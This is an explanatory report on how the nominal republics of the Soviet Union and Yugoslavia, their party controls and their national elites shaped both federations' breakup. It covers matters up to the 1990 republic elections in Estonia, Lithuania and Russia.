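# How the nominal republics of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia shaped the breakup of both states

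## What were the republics, and who ruled them?

The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were communist federations whose main parts were national republics. Each republic had its own parliament, government, constitution and borders, and nearly all were named after a nation, as Ukraine and Croatia were. Both federations broke up in 1991 and 1992, and their internal boundaries became international borders. All fifteen Soviet republics became independent states. Four of Yugoslavia's six republics left, and the other two, Serbia and Montenegro, together formed a smaller Yugoslavia.

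For decades before that, Communist parties had made the important decisions in both countries, and the republics' parliaments had voted as the party wished. But the Yugoslav republics had plenty of independent power by the mid-1970s, while the Soviet republics had little until the late 1980s.

Political scientists call such states ethnofederal, meaning that they are federations in which at least some regions are deliberately tied to particular ethnic or national groups. *Divided We Stand* (Hale 2004) adds that the country must have a minimum of democracy, including direct elections to the regional governments, because regional autonomy means little without them. By that test, the Soviet Union was only a "latent" ethnofederation until its republics held elections in 1990. *Federalism in Eastern Europe during and after Communism* (Hughes 2017) uses the word more loosely and dates Soviet ethnofederalism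 from the 1920s. The disagreement is mostly about a label, but Hale's condition highlights how odd it was that the federal structure existed for nearly seventy years before anyone could gain power in a republic by winning an election.

### The units and their ranks

The Soviet Union had 53 national territories, which Brubaker (1994) describes in *Nationhood and the national question in the Soviet Union and post-Soviet Eurasia* as a four-tier hierarchy. A territory's titular nation is the group it was named after.

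| Rank | Number | Of these, inside Russia | Standing on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union republic | 15 | (Russia was itself one of the 15) | Sovereign state with its own constitution and a right to secede |
| Autonomous republic | 20 | 16 | Own constitution and parliament, no right to secede |
| Autonomous region | 8 | 5 | Governed under a law passed by the union republic's parliament |
| Autonomous area | 10 | 10 | The same, and part of a larger territory or region |

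The fifteen union republics were Russia, Ukraine, Byelorussia (now Belarus), Moldavia (now Moldova), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). This report calls the units in the three lower tiers autonomous units. For example, Tatarstan was an autonomous republic inside Russia, Abkhazia was an autonomous republic inside Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region inside Azerbaijan.

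Russia held more than half of the Soviet population and 31 of the 38 autonomous units. It was the Soviet Union's core republic, meaning the republic that belongs to a federation's largest national group.

Yugoslavia had a simpler structure, with six republics (Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia) and two autonomous provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, both inside Serbia. Bosnia and Herzegovina, shared by Muslims, Serbs and Croats, was the only republic without a titular nation. Serbia was the core republic and the dominant one, with 42 percent of the population by Hale's figures, compared with 20 percent for Croatia, the next largest. Unlike Russia, it never had a majority of the federation's population.

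### One party above many governments

Formal power is the authority that law assigns to a body, and real power is the ability to get decisions carried out. In many countries there is a gap between the two. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, 2019) traces two centuries of such gaps in Latin America, where governments adopted republican constitutions and then ignored, suspended or rewrote them. In the Soviet Union the gap was unusually wide, and the party leadership maintained it on purpose.

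Even on paper, the republics had less power than their titles implied. Article 76 of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR's *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977) defined a union republic as a "sovereign Soviet socialist state" with independent authority over everything outside a list of union powers. The list included the armed forces, state security, foreign trade, money and credit, prices, wages, the economic plan and the budget. Its last item was any other matter of "All-Union importance", so the centre (the federal government and party leadership in Moscow) could lawfully intervene in almost any field. Union law prevailed wherever a republic's law conflicted with it.

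The party had no federal structure. The Russian Communist Party's *Centralization of the Communist Party* (1919) contains the resolution on organisation that a party congress adopted that March, when Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania and Byelorussia were nominally separate Soviet republics. The delegates accepted the separate republics but insisted on a single party. They gave the central committees of the Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian Communists the rank of regional committees, "wholly subordinated" to the Central Committee in Moscow. Members had to carry out an order before they could appeal against it. The Central Committee had the final word on who worked where, though provincial and city committees made the postings in their own areas. The party kept this design in outline until its last years. It allowed one organisation to rule through fifteen governments, because a republic's ministers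 had to obey instructions as party members even where they might have had the legal right to refuse.

The party exercised much of its daily control through appointments. Party committees at each level kept a list of posts that nobody could fill without their approval. The list was called the nomenklatura, and the word also came to mean the people in those posts. The list included many posts outside the party, and some of the people who held them were not Communists.

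The first secretary of a Soviet republic's Communist Party was the republic's real head and usually came from the titular nation. The second secretary was usually a Russian or a Ukrainian. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships*, he controlled appointments and kept the republic subordinate to Moscow. Within those limits, a first secretary could stay in office for a very long time and build a large network of clients. Sharaf Rashidov ran Uzbekistan from 1959 until he died in 1983, and Dinmukhamed Kunaev ran Kazakhstan from 1964 to 1986.

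The government ministries also limited the republics' autonomy. Under Article 142 of the 1977 Soviet constitution, many republic ministries answered to both the republic's Council of Ministers and the ministry of the same name in Moscow. Some industries answered only to Moscow. The KGB, the security police, was a union body with a branch in each republic. In Lithuania, the second secretary supervised the party department that oversaw both the KGB branch and the courts.

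### How Lithuania got a new leader in 1974

The choice of a new Lithuanian party leader in 1974 shows how these controls worked together and where they failed. Antanas Sniečkus, who had led the party since 1940, died on 22 January that year. *The Role of the Second Party Secretary* (Grybkauskas, 2013) reconstructs what followed from archives, memoirs and long interviews with Valerii Kharazov, the second secretary at the time. Lithuanian officials called second secretaries "governors-general" behind their backs.

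Stalin's 1936 constitution was then in force. Under its Article 15, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reprints in *The Stalin Constitution*, each union republic exercised state authority independently, except in matters the constitution assigned to the union. Voters elected the republic's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, which formed the government. The first secretary was outside this structure because he held a party office. Under party rules, the Lithuanian party's own Central Committee, a body of senior local Communists, elected him.

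On the day Sniečkus died, the local party leadership made Juozas Maniušis, the head of Lithuania's government, chairman of the funeral committee. By Soviet custom, the person who held that post succeeded the dead leader. Maniušis was a Lithuanian from Russia who spoke Lithuanian with difficulty. Mikhail Suslov, a senior member of the Politburo (the small committee at the top of the Soviet party), favoured him, but several of Sniečkus's old associates did not. One of them, Kazimieras Liaudis, had known the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev before the war. Liaudis asked another old acquaintance, the Ukrainian party leader Vladimir Shcherbitskii, to telephone Brezhnev, and Maniušis's candidacy stalled.

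Kharazov then canvassed the Lithuanian officials and recorded 47 opinions. Petras Griškevičius, the Vilnius city party secretary, was the first choice in 12 of them and a possible choice in 29 more. Maniušis was nobody's first choice. Liaudis and the head of the Lithuanian KGB both told Kharazov that they would speak against Maniušis if his name came before the Central Committee. Kharazov had reason to take that seriously, because about ten years earlier the Central Committee in neighbouring Byelorussia had failed to elect the man Moscow wanted.

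On 5 February he took the notebook to Moscow and talked with Suslov for two and a half hours. The party Secretariat approved Griškevičius the same day. A few days later Kharazov told Griškevičius of the decision on a hill outside the centre of Vilnius, where no one could overhear. Griškevičius then travelled to Moscow as an ordinary passenger and went before the Politburo, almost certainly on 14 February. Party secretaries there reproached him for nationalism in his republic. On 18 February an official from Moscow introduced him to the Lithuanian Central Committee, and its members elected him.

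Grybkauskas concludes that historians have overrated Moscow's control, and the episode partly supports him. Suslov did not get the man he preferred. Lithuanian officials had something close to a veto, though they could not openly propose their own candidate. The story should be treated with some caution because much of it comes from Kharazov, who liked to present himself as the clever go-between. He chose the people he questioned, and Suslov asked him whether Griškevičius had once been his subordinate. The Politburo's papers from those years remain closed to researchers.

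Officials exercised the local veto through a private telephone call and the threat of a scene at a party meeting. Lithuania's parliament and government, which were sovereign on paper, took no part as institutions. The veto held only as long as leaders in Moscow tolerated it. In Latvia in 1959, they had purged the local party and installed a first secretary of their choosing.

### Yugoslavia was different by the 1970s

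Yugoslavia's Communists copied the Soviet design after the Second World War and then loosened it. Hughes describes the republics' party leaderships as turning into "semi-independent fiefdoms", and the 1974 constitution let each republic and province block federal decisions. The Wilson Center's *One Hypothesis on the Different Outcomes of Soviet and Yugoslav State Collapse* includes the judgement that the Yugoslav centre (the federal authorities in Belgrade) "barely existed by the 1980s". This is somewhat overstated, since the federation still had an army, but it is a fair description of civilian politics.

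Until his death in 1980, Josip Broz Tito alone could still overrule a republic. He forced out the Croatian leadership in 1971 and the Serbian leadership in 1972. Nobody at the centre inherited that authority. So by 1980 Yugoslav republics already had much of what Soviet republics acquired only around 1990, with the major exception of competitive elections.

### Dormant institutions and facades

A dormant institution is a body or rule that exists in law and has little independent power, but could be used if the power above it weakened. The political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann (2017) applies the term to Russia's present-day parliament in *How Regime Self-Preservation Could Accidentally Democratize Russia*. She argues that such bodies have legal powers that everyone has forgotten, and that they tend to become active when rule through personal ties and informal practices weakens. Her example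 is Italy's Fascist Grand Council, which for years had done what Benito Mussolini wanted. In July 1943, with the war going badly, its members voted against him, and the king used the vote as grounds to dismiss him.

A facade institution is a body kept for appearance while decisions are made elsewhere. Some facade institutions are dormant, meaning they could one day make decisions themselves, and others could not. While the real rulers are strong, the two kinds can look exactly alike from outside, which makes the term "dormant" much easier to apply after an institution has begun to act than before.

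The constitutional scholar Karl Loewenstein made a related distinction between nominal and semantic constitutions, summarised in Wikipedia's *Karl Loewenstein*. Officials do not yet follow a nominal constitution but might come to follow it later. A semantic constitution puts the existing rulers' monopoly of power into legal form. The Soviet constitution of 1977 contained both kinds of text. Article 6, which made the Communist Party the "leading and guiding force" of Soviet society, was semantic, and the encyclopedia entry *Constitution of 1977* describes it as one of the document's accurate statements. The articles on the sovereignty of the republics were nominal. They described nothing that existed in 1977, but republic politicians were acting on them a little over a decade later.

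Brubaker would object to calling the republics empty even before that. He grants that their sovereignty was a constitutional fiction, but the republics also gave national officials and intellectuals a real and lasting institutional base.

### The leaders and the dates

Four men dominate accounts of the two breakups. Tito led Yugoslavia from the end of the Second World War until his death in 1980, in later years as president for life. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and began reforms that loosened the party's hold on the country. Boris Yeltsin, a party official who had fallen out with Gorbachev, became head of the Russian republic's parliament in 1990 and its elected president in 1991, and used the republic to challenge the Soviet central government. Slobodan Milošević took over the Serbian party in 1986 and built his power on Serb grievances, especially over Kosovo.

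As late as July 1988 the Soviet leadership expected to manage the republics from above. A conference of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) that month promised them wider rights within a renewed federation in *On Internationality Relations* (1988). Four months later Estonia's parliament issued the first declaration of sovereignty, which placed the republic's laws above federal laws but stopped short of independence.

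| Year | Soviet Union | Yugoslavia |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | July: party conference promises the republics wider rights. November: Estonia declares sovereignty. | |
| 1989 | December: Lithuania's Communist Party breaks with the Soviet party. | March: Serbia cuts back the autonomy of Kosovo and Vojvodina. 28 June: Milošević addresses a mass rally in Kosovo. |
| 1990 | From February: republics hold contested elections. 11 March: Lithuania declares independence. 12 June: Russia declares sovereignty. | January: the ruling party falls apart at its congress. April to December: the republics hold contested elections. |
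| 1991 | January: Soviet troops kill civilians in Vilnius. 19–21 August: a hardliners' coup fails. 8 December: the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare the union at an end. 25 December: Gorbachev resigns. | 25 June: Slovenia and Croatia declare independence, and fighting follows in both. September: Macedonians vote for independence. |
| 1992 | | March: Bosnia and Herzegovina declares independence. April: full-scale war begins there, and Serbia and Montenegro form a new Yugoslavia. |

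## Why were Soviet republics created, and what did they really have?

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917 and soon renamed themselves Communists, did not originally want a federation. Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, believed that nations had the right to secede, but that those that stayed should live under one central government. In 1913 Joseph Stalin, the party's specialist on the subject, was willing to offer regional autonomy, though Hughes notes that he meant it for only a few multicultural regions. But in 1918 the Bolsheviks declared Russia a federation of national republics.

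### Why they changed their minds

The Russian Empire fell apart, and after the First World War Ukraine, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan were each independent for one to four years, according to Linz and Stepan (1996) in *The Problems of "Stateness" and Transitions*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed independent until 1940. The Red Army recovered most of the other lost territories, but the Bolsheviks had few supporters among non-Russian peasants and needed local people to govern them. In Brubaker's account, Lenin adopted federalism as a practical way to rebuild state authority and win loyalty in the borderlands, and expected it to be temporary.

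Slezkine (1994), in *The USSR as a Communal Apartment*, gives more weight to conviction. Lenin pushed the policy through even though many Bolsheviks thought it absurd. In the spring of 1918 one of them, M. I. Latsis, complained about the endless "breeding of republics". At the March 1919 congress, which placed the Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian parties under Moscow, Nikolai Bukharin and Georgii Piatakov attacked national self-determination for putting nationality before class.

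Lenin replied that nations existed whether or not Communists recognised them. He said the Bashkirs, a Turkic people of the Urals, had learned to associate the name "Great Russian" with cheating and oppression, and no decree could change that quickly. He added that in less developed nations the workers had not yet turned against their clergy, so an appeal to class alone would fail there. Lenin won the vote, although the trade union leader Mikhail Tomskii remarked that nobody in the room thought national movements desirable. Most delegates seem to have accepted them as a necessary evil.

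The party planned to use nationality to overcome it. Schools, courts and newspapers in local languages were meant to reduce the distrust, carry the socialist message, and help poorer peoples catch up with central Russia. *Incomplete Revolution* (Suny, 1991) describes official policy as including the expectation that the nations would then draw closer together and perhaps merge. The party never set a date for this, and Stalin told a congress in 1930 that national differences would last for a long time even after a worldwide revolution.

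Brubaker and Slezkine disagree less than they seem to. Lenin sincerely believed that nations were real and had rights, but only the civil war convinced him that they should have their own governments within the Soviet state.

### The dispute of 1922

By 1922 Russia, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan were formally separate republics under one party. Stalin proposed to bring the other five into the Russian republic as autonomous republics, the status Tatarstan already had. In a letter to Lenin on 22 September, he worried that Moscow had made a show of liberalism on the national question during the civil war, and that young Communists in the borderlands now took its talk of independence at face value and refused to treat it as a game.

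The Georgian party leadership and Lenin both rejected the plan. Lenin proposed that Russia join a new union as an equal member. Stalin complained of "national liberalism" but gave way, and the republics formed the Soviet Union on 30 December. That day and the next, Lenin, now seriously ill, dictated notes doubting whether even this arrangement left the republics enough power. He suggested that the union might keep only military and diplomatic affairs and return everything else to the republics. He conceded that Moscow and the republics would coordinate less well, but thought the party's authority could make up for that.

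Lenin got his way on the form of the union, but the centre kept far more power than he had suggested in those notes. The Second Congress of Soviets' *First Union Constitution* (1924) gave Moscow sole control of foreign affairs, the armed forces, foreign trade, transport and the post. In industry, food supply, labour, finance and inspection, the republics had their own commissariats (ministries), but these had to carry out Moscow's orders. The republics kept agriculture, the interior, justice, education, health and welfare, though the union set general principles for the courts, schools and public health. A union political police directed the local branches. The union could also annul any act of a republic that conflicted with the constitution.

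The legal form still mattered in the long run. Stalin's plan would have made Ukraine and Georgia parts of Russia, whereas Lenin's made Ukraine, on paper, a sovereign member of a union, with the right to leave it, and made Russia a republic distinct from the union. Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan entered as a single Transcaucasian republic and became separate union republics only in 1936.

### Local officials and local languages

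The party began to staff the non-Russian territories with local people in the early 1920s. It called this policy *korenizatsiia*, usually translated as indigenisation, and applied it to party posts, government offices, courts, trade unions and colleges. Soviet writers called the officials who rose this way "cadres", a word for trained and trusted personnel. Stalin had explained the reasoning in 1920, when he said that Soviet power would become "near and dear" to the minorities only if people who knew their customs and language ran it.

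Slezkine reports that by 1927, 93.7 percent of Ukrainian and 90.2 percent of Byelorussian primary pupils were taught in the language of their nationality. He also reports that publishers were producing books in 66 languages by 1928, up from 40 in 1913, and that Abkhazia, a small territory inside Georgia, had 43 Armenian schools, 41 Greek, 27 Russian, two Estonian and two German.

Ethnographers helped draw the borders, mostly by language, but the party overruled them when a border caused practical problems. For example, Kazakh officials wanted three districts near Tashkent, the largest city in Uzbekistan. An arbitration commission objected that the transfer would put parts of the city's canals on Kazakh land and cut the Central Asian railway. Slezkine argues that officials in Moscow generally wanted accurate national borders and did not see them as a way to divide and rule.

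Not everyone welcomed these policies. Some parents preferred Russian schools, which offered more opportunities, but one official answered that "we cannot take the desires of parents into account". Russians in the Tatar republic complained that Tatars now had all the power and that nobody would hire a Russian.

The campaign grew more ambitious after 1928. In December 1929 the Uzbek government gave officials in several of its main offices two months to learn Uzbek. But in December 1932, during the famine, the Soviet leadership blamed grain collection failures on the handling of Ukrainisation and ended the policy in Ukrainian-speaking districts of Russia. Over the next few years the party abolished most of the small national districts and village councils. The terror of 1937 and 1938 killed many of the republics' leaders. From 1938 every non-Russian school had to teach Russian as a subject.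 The union also took over work that the 1924 constitution had left to the republics, including agriculture and the police.

This was only a partial reversal. Slezkine describes it as a narrowing, in which the state favoured fewer nationalities but cultivated those more intensively. During this narrowing, the 1936 constitution raised Kazakhstan and Kirghizia to union republics. Stalin deported whole peoples during the Second World War, among them the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars, and dissolved their territories, but, as Brubaker points out, he never attacked the system of national republics itself. Moscow dropped indigenisation as an active campaign in the 1930s, but officials in the republics went on favouring their own nationals, and the centre generally let them.

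### Nationality in the land and in the passport

Brubaker argues that the Soviet state built nationality into its institutions in two separate ways, by dividing the land into national territories and the people into nationalities.

The second division dates from 1932, when the government introduced internal passports to control migration and tie peasants to the new collective farms. The passport recorded the holder's nationality, although the controls would have worked as well without it. At first people declared their own nationality, but later they inherited it from their parents and could not change it by moving to another republic or adopting another language. Only the children of mixed marriages could choose between their parents' nationalities, and they could do so only once, at sixteen.

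According to Qalam's *The National Question and the 'Friendship of the Peoples'*, this entry, known as the fifth line, could open the way to study and work or ruin a life. It often helped members of a titular nation in their own republic, but it harmed Jews in particular, and most children with one Jewish parent chose the other parent's nationality. Brubaker thinks such choices contributed substantially to the fall in the recorded Jewish population, from 2.2 million in 1959 to 1.4 million in 1989.

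The borders of the Soviet Union's national territories did not match where its nationalities lived. In 1989 more than 73 million Soviet citizens, a quarter of the total, either lived outside their nation's territory or belonged to a nationality that had none. They included 25 million Russians outside Russia, a third of all Armenians and nearly three-quarters of all Tatars. This produced two conflicting ideas of what a nation was entitled to. One treated a nation as a territory, so Estonia belonged to the Estonians and their language should come first there. The other treated a nation as a group of people, which gave a Russian in Estonia a claim to Russian schools and Russian-speaking offices. The Soviet state partly accepted both ideas, leaving each side with a grievance.

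The Soviet state never applied nationality to the country as a whole, which Brubaker regards as the unusual part. Hungary before the First World War also had many peoples, but its rulers insisted that there was one Hungarian nation and that everyone should join it. Britain and Canada recognise Scots and French Canadians as nations while promoting a wider British or Canadian one. Soviet leaders did neither. From the 1960s they spoke of a "Soviet People", but they defined it as above nations and distinct from them. Nor did they turn the state into a Russian nation-state, although Russians dominated it. Passports could list a citizen's nationality as Georgian or Russian, but never as Soviet. Yugoslavia was similar in most respects, except that people there could register as Yugoslavs, and in 1981 just over 5 percent did.

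Most Western specialists treated these national institutions as merely symbolic because the republics could not govern themselves. Brubaker replies that the institutions gave national officials and intellectuals a base, affected who got into university, and led people to see politics in national terms, so that when Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed controls in the late 1980s, sovereignty was the obvious thing to claim. The regime could have abolished these institutions if they had been harmless or useless. Soviet officials and scholars debated in the 1950s and 1960s whether the republics had outlived their purpose, and in the 1970s the authorities considered abolishing legal nationality, but they kept both.

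Brubaker attributes political action to "institutionally constituted national elites", meaning people who held a position because the state had defined a republic, a ministry or a writers' union as Ukrainian or Georgian. He does not assume that Ukrainians or Georgians were united groups with a single will. The Russians outside Russia are useful evidence that such positions mattered. They had a legal nationality, and Moscow tried to rally them against the republics' independence, but they had no governments of their own. Apart from some strikes against language laws, they played a minor part in the struggle between Moscow and the republics. The comparison is imperfect because these Russians could also hope that Moscow would look after them.

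In a later version of the article, *Nationhood and the National Question in the Soviet Union and Its Successor States* (1996), Brubaker writes that the Soviet state thereby "prepared the way for its own demise". He is describing an unintended result. The policy was supposed to contain nationalism, which it did for decades, and gradually make nationality meaningless, which it never came close to doing.

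### What a republic had and what Moscow kept

By the 1970s, a typical union republic other than Russia had most of the organisations of a small state. The table lists them alongside the powers the centre held.

| Field | The republic | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Party | A Communist Party with its own Central Committee and usually a first secretary from the titular nation | Approval of senior appointments, and the second secretary |
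| Government | A Council of Ministers and several dozen ministries and agencies | The economic plan, most heavy industry and most of the money |
| Parliament | A Supreme Soviet that passed the republic's laws | Union laws, which took precedence |
| Force | Ordinary police and a KGB branch | The army and command of the KGB |
| Learning | An academy of sciences, universities, and schools in the titular language | Russian as the common language, and the top posts in the most specialised fields |
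| Culture | Unions of writers, artists and architects, a press and broadcasting | Limits on what anyone could publish |
| Foreign relations | A right on paper, from 1944, to make treaties | Nearly all real diplomacy |

Ukraine and Byelorussia even had seats at the United Nations, which Moscow had obtained for the sake of the extra votes.

The careers that the republics offered their titular nations probably mattered more than the republics' formal titles. Roeder (1998), in *Liberalization and Ethnic Entrepreneurs in the Soviet Successor States*, describes how the titular nation came to hold the best posts in each territory, including head of the writers' union, president of the academy and rector of the main universities. Georgians were 67 percent of Georgia's population in 1970 and 83 percent of its students. Moldavians were under two-thirds of their republic's population in the mid-1980s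 but took at least 80 percent of the places in law and business at its leading university. An ambitious Georgian could spend a whole career in Georgia. Only a few people, such as nuclear physicists, ballet dancers and politicians who wanted to reach the top, had to compete in Russian-speaking Moscow.

Almost none of them reached that top level. Linz and Stepan quote the political scientist Seweryn Bialer, who wrote in 1980 that the central party secretariat had no non-Russians and that only three of the roughly 150 top officials in its apparatus were not Slavs. Bialer also said that in nearly every republic Russians held the key posts of second secretary, head of the KGB and commander of the troops stationed there. He overstated how consistently Russians headed the KGB. Roeder finds that by the 1980s officials from the titular nationalities had moved into internal security as well, and a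 Lithuanian, Juozas Petkevičius, headed the Lithuanian KGB in 1974.

Bialer warned that the republics' institutions, which local elites ran, were a "ready-made vehicle" for a fight over autonomy. It was therefore possible to recognise the republics as dormant institutions before they became active, but few people in power did. In his book *Perestroika* (1987), Gorbachev presented the nationalities policy as a success. Two of his senior colleagues on opposite sides of the reform debate, Aleksandr Yakovlev and Yegor Ligachev, later told Linz and Stepan that they had given nationalism little thought when the reforms began.

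### Why loyal officials turned to protest

The same kinds of officials who had kept the republics quiet for decades were leading protests by 1989. In *Soviet Federalism and Ethnic Mobilization*, Roeder (1991) tries to explain this change without assuming that the officials had always been secret nationalists.

In his account, Moscow gave local cadres in the republics good careers and a monopoly over everything a political movement needs. They decided who could use the newspapers, broadcasting stations, auditoriums and public squares, and only members of the official unions could publish or exhibit. Anyone who wanted to organise in the nation's name therefore needed the cadres' consent. The cadres kept the peace by refusing it, because Moscow could dismiss them for allowing trouble.

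The threat of dismissal then weakened. On 1 January 1960 the first secretaries of the union republics had served 4.5 years on average. The average rose to 8.7 years by 1970 and 12 by 1980. Over that time, these leaders filled their republics with loyal clients, and removing them became risky because they could obstruct Moscow's policies or let a crowd gather. In 1986 Gorbachev replaced Kunaev in Kazakhstan with Gennadii Kolbin, a Russian from outside the republic, and Kazakhs demonstrated and rioted in the capital for days.

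Once elections were contested, officials who had needed Moscow's approval needed local votes. Roeder's later chapter treats this as the main reason formerly loyal Communists took up national demands so quickly. These officials already controlled the offices, newspapers and meeting halls. Members of cultural organisations, including the writers' unions and academies, also helped to found the popular movements of 1988 and 1989 in Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine.

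Roeder used the same reasoning in 1991 to explain why Estonians, Latvians, Lithuanians, Georgians and Armenians, despite doing well on most measures of education or income, were far more assertive than the peoples of Central Asia. The advantaged nations, he argued, had large educated classes that could both organise a movement and staff a government. They also needed Moscow less, since its policies shifted investment and opportunities towards poorer regions. Central Asian officials had more to lose, because they relied on the centre for money and for the preferential treatment that had put them in office.

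His 1998 chapter describes Tuva, a lower-ranking republic inside Russia, after the Soviet breakup. Subsidies from Moscow made up 90 percent of Tuva's budget, and in 1992 its deputies refused to hold a referendum on independence. The chapter also helps explain why so many quarrels were about federal powers. Regional leaders preferred keeping local taxes to receiving an equal or larger grant, because they could choose who got the tax money.

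In *The Parade of Sovereignties*, Hale (2000) tested rival explanations of separatism on 45 Soviet regions. The richest regions, the least assimilated and those with the most autonomy tended to be the most separatist. Separatism also spread by example from one region to another. The results on wealth and autonomy support Roeder, while the result on assimilation suggests that culture also mattered.

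Another explanation is that Estonians or Georgians had a stronger national feeling. Roeder objects that this is often circular, because the evidence for the feeling is the protest it is meant to explain. The objection is fair, but in the Baltic case there is evidence besides the protests. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent for two decades until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. Linz and Stepan doubt that anything could have kept the three in the union. Roeder's account works better for Ukraine or Kazakhstan, where people who had made their careers under Moscow changed sides.

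### Russia was the exception

Russia had a parliament, a Council of Ministers and its own ministries, but until 1990 it had no Communist Party of its own. It also had no academy of sciences or KGB of its own. The Soviet party, academy and KGB dealt with Russia directly.

Russia's different treatment began with the Bolshevik idea that Russians had been the oppressors and did not need a nation built for them. Slezkine borrows a 1924 official's comparison of the Soviet Union to a communal apartment in which each republic had its own room. The Russians lived in the large space in the middle, which nobody had marked as theirs. A separate Russian party was also a political risk, because it would have contained more than half of all Soviet Communists and its leader could have challenged the leader of the union. Nikita Khrushchev set up a bureau for Russian affairs inside the Soviet Central Committee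 in 1956, but he chaired it himself, and Leonid Brezhnev abolished it ten years later.

Russians had fewer national organisations than the Estonians, which some of them resented. But most of the union's main institutions stood on Russian soil, Russians held most of the senior posts, and many regarded the whole union as their country. Brubaker adds that this overlap between Russia and the union made Russia a possible replacement for the centre, because Soviet generals and administrators could transfer their loyalty to it without relocating. Russia acquired its own Communist Party in June 1990 and its own KGB in May 1991. In November 1991 Boris Yeltsin re-established the Russian Academy of Sciences by decree, and it took over the Soviet academy's institutes and property.

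## How did the Soviet republics become rival governments?

Estonia was the first republic to put its own laws above Moscow's, and it did so through an ordinary Soviet parliament. On 16 November 1988 its Supreme Soviet, whose deputies had won their seats in uncontested elections, declared Estonia sovereign by 258 votes to 1, with five abstentions. The republic's Communist Party fully backed the declaration.

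Mikhail Gorbachev had provoked them with amendments to the Soviet constitution. He wanted a stronger national parliament and an executive presidency, and many people in the Baltic republics thought he was creating them by taking powers from the republics. Officials of the Popular Front, Estonia's main reform movement, said that more than 2.6 million of the region's 7.8 million people had signed petitions against the plan.

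Leaders of the Estonian party and government drafted the resolutions themselves, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Parliament in Estonia Declares 'Sovereignty'*, and television and radio carried the debate live across the republic. The deputies were willing to leave foreign relations and defence to Moscow, but little else. They voted 254 to 7 to change the republic's constitution so that they could refuse Soviet laws, and asked for a new treaty between the republics and the union.

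Soviet constitutions had called Estonia sovereign for decades. Maruste (2024), in *The Road to Estonian Statehood*, argues that Soviet leaders were so disturbed because politicians were now using the word in something close to its real meaning. He also thinks the Estonian leaders acted because they felt they had to. Hundreds of thousands of people had been gathering at song festivals and demonstrations, and the party had no practised way of dealing with peaceful crowds that large. The old parliament gained new force because local officials had more to fear from the public than from Moscow. That force was still limited, and Maruste notes that nobody ever put the accompanying constitutional changes into practice.

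Moscow responded mildly by its own past standards. On 26 November the Presidium, which acted for the Soviet parliament between sessions, ruled the Estonian acts invalid, and Gorbachev called them "erroneous". But he also accepted changes to more than half of his amendments and promised to protect the republics' rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revised Amendments Would Protect 'Sovereign Rights'*. He left the Estonian leaders in office, whereas the Soviet leadership had purged the Latvian party in 1959. The Estonian parliament then debated for another three hours and voted to keep its veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estonia Defies Moscow, Claims Right to Veto*.

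Two parliaments had now given opposite rulings on the same question, and there was no court that both would accept. The contest that followed became known as the "war of laws".

### Leaders begin to need votes

The Communist Party's monopoly rested on Article 6 of the Soviet constitution, which officials had read as banning any competing party, according to the Deseret News article *Article 6 is key to communist rule*. The republics had copies of the article in their own constitutions, and in early December 1989 Lithuania's parliament abolished its copy and legalised other parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pravda Backs Communist Party as Guiding Force in Society*. A few days later the Congress of People's Deputies, the new national parliament, voted 1,139 to 839 against discussing the union's version, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

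For three months the Congress resisted amending Article 6 of the Soviet constitution. In February 1990 some 200,000 people marched in Moscow for a change to the constitution, and on 14 March the Congress amended the article, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Abolition of the 6th Article of the Soviet Constitution 20 years ago* (2010). By then Lithuanians had voted in a multi-party election.

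All fifteen republics elected new parliaments in 1990, though Gorbachev had not planned these elections as a way to strengthen the republics. The US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitored human rights in Europe, sent observers to many of the votes. Its report *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991) describes Gorbachev's approval of the elections as a concession that striking miners forced from him in July 1989. The union constitution required each republic to elect a large congress, which would then choose a smaller working parliament, the Supreme Soviet. According to Wikipedia's *1990 Soviet Union regional elections*, most republics other than Russia ignored this and elected their Supreme Soviets directly.

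In Lithuania, the prospect of an election quickly changed how Communists behaved. In December 1989 the Lithuanian party broke with the Soviet party and made statehood its main goal. Its popularity rose substantially, according to a poll cited in the CIA's *Baltic Nationalists Press Ahead*, and some senior members of Sąjūdis, the national movement, began to worry that it would win only half of the 141 seats in the Supreme Soviet of the Lithuanian SSR. In the *Election Program of Sąjūdis* (1990), printed in the journal Lituanus, the movement's candidates promised to use their seats to restore an independent Lithuania. Sąjūdis won comfortably on 24 February 1990.

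In Russia the main reform alliance, Democratic Russia, was only weeks old when the campaign began. According to *The Problems of "Stateness" and Transitions*, it ran 5,000 candidates for councils at every level and won 57 of Moscow's 65 seats in the Russian Congress of People's Deputies. It still held at most 30 percent of the Congress's seats, and most of the other deputies came from the old system. But those deputies now answered to voters in Russia too, and this affected how they voted in the Congress.

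Estonians had an alternative to the Soviet parliament, and its fate is good evidence of how much the existing institutions mattered. Activists who regarded Soviet rule as an illegal occupation had registered the citizens of the pre-war republic and their descendants. On 24 February 1990, 557,613 of them elected the Congress of Estonia. Its founders could claim that it had a more legitimate mandate than the Supreme Soviet, because the Supreme Soviet election on 18 March was open to everyone living in the republic, including Soviet soldiers. The citizens' movement was also very popular. Maruste cites a survey from that February in which 88 percent approved of it and 94 percent approved of the Popular Front.

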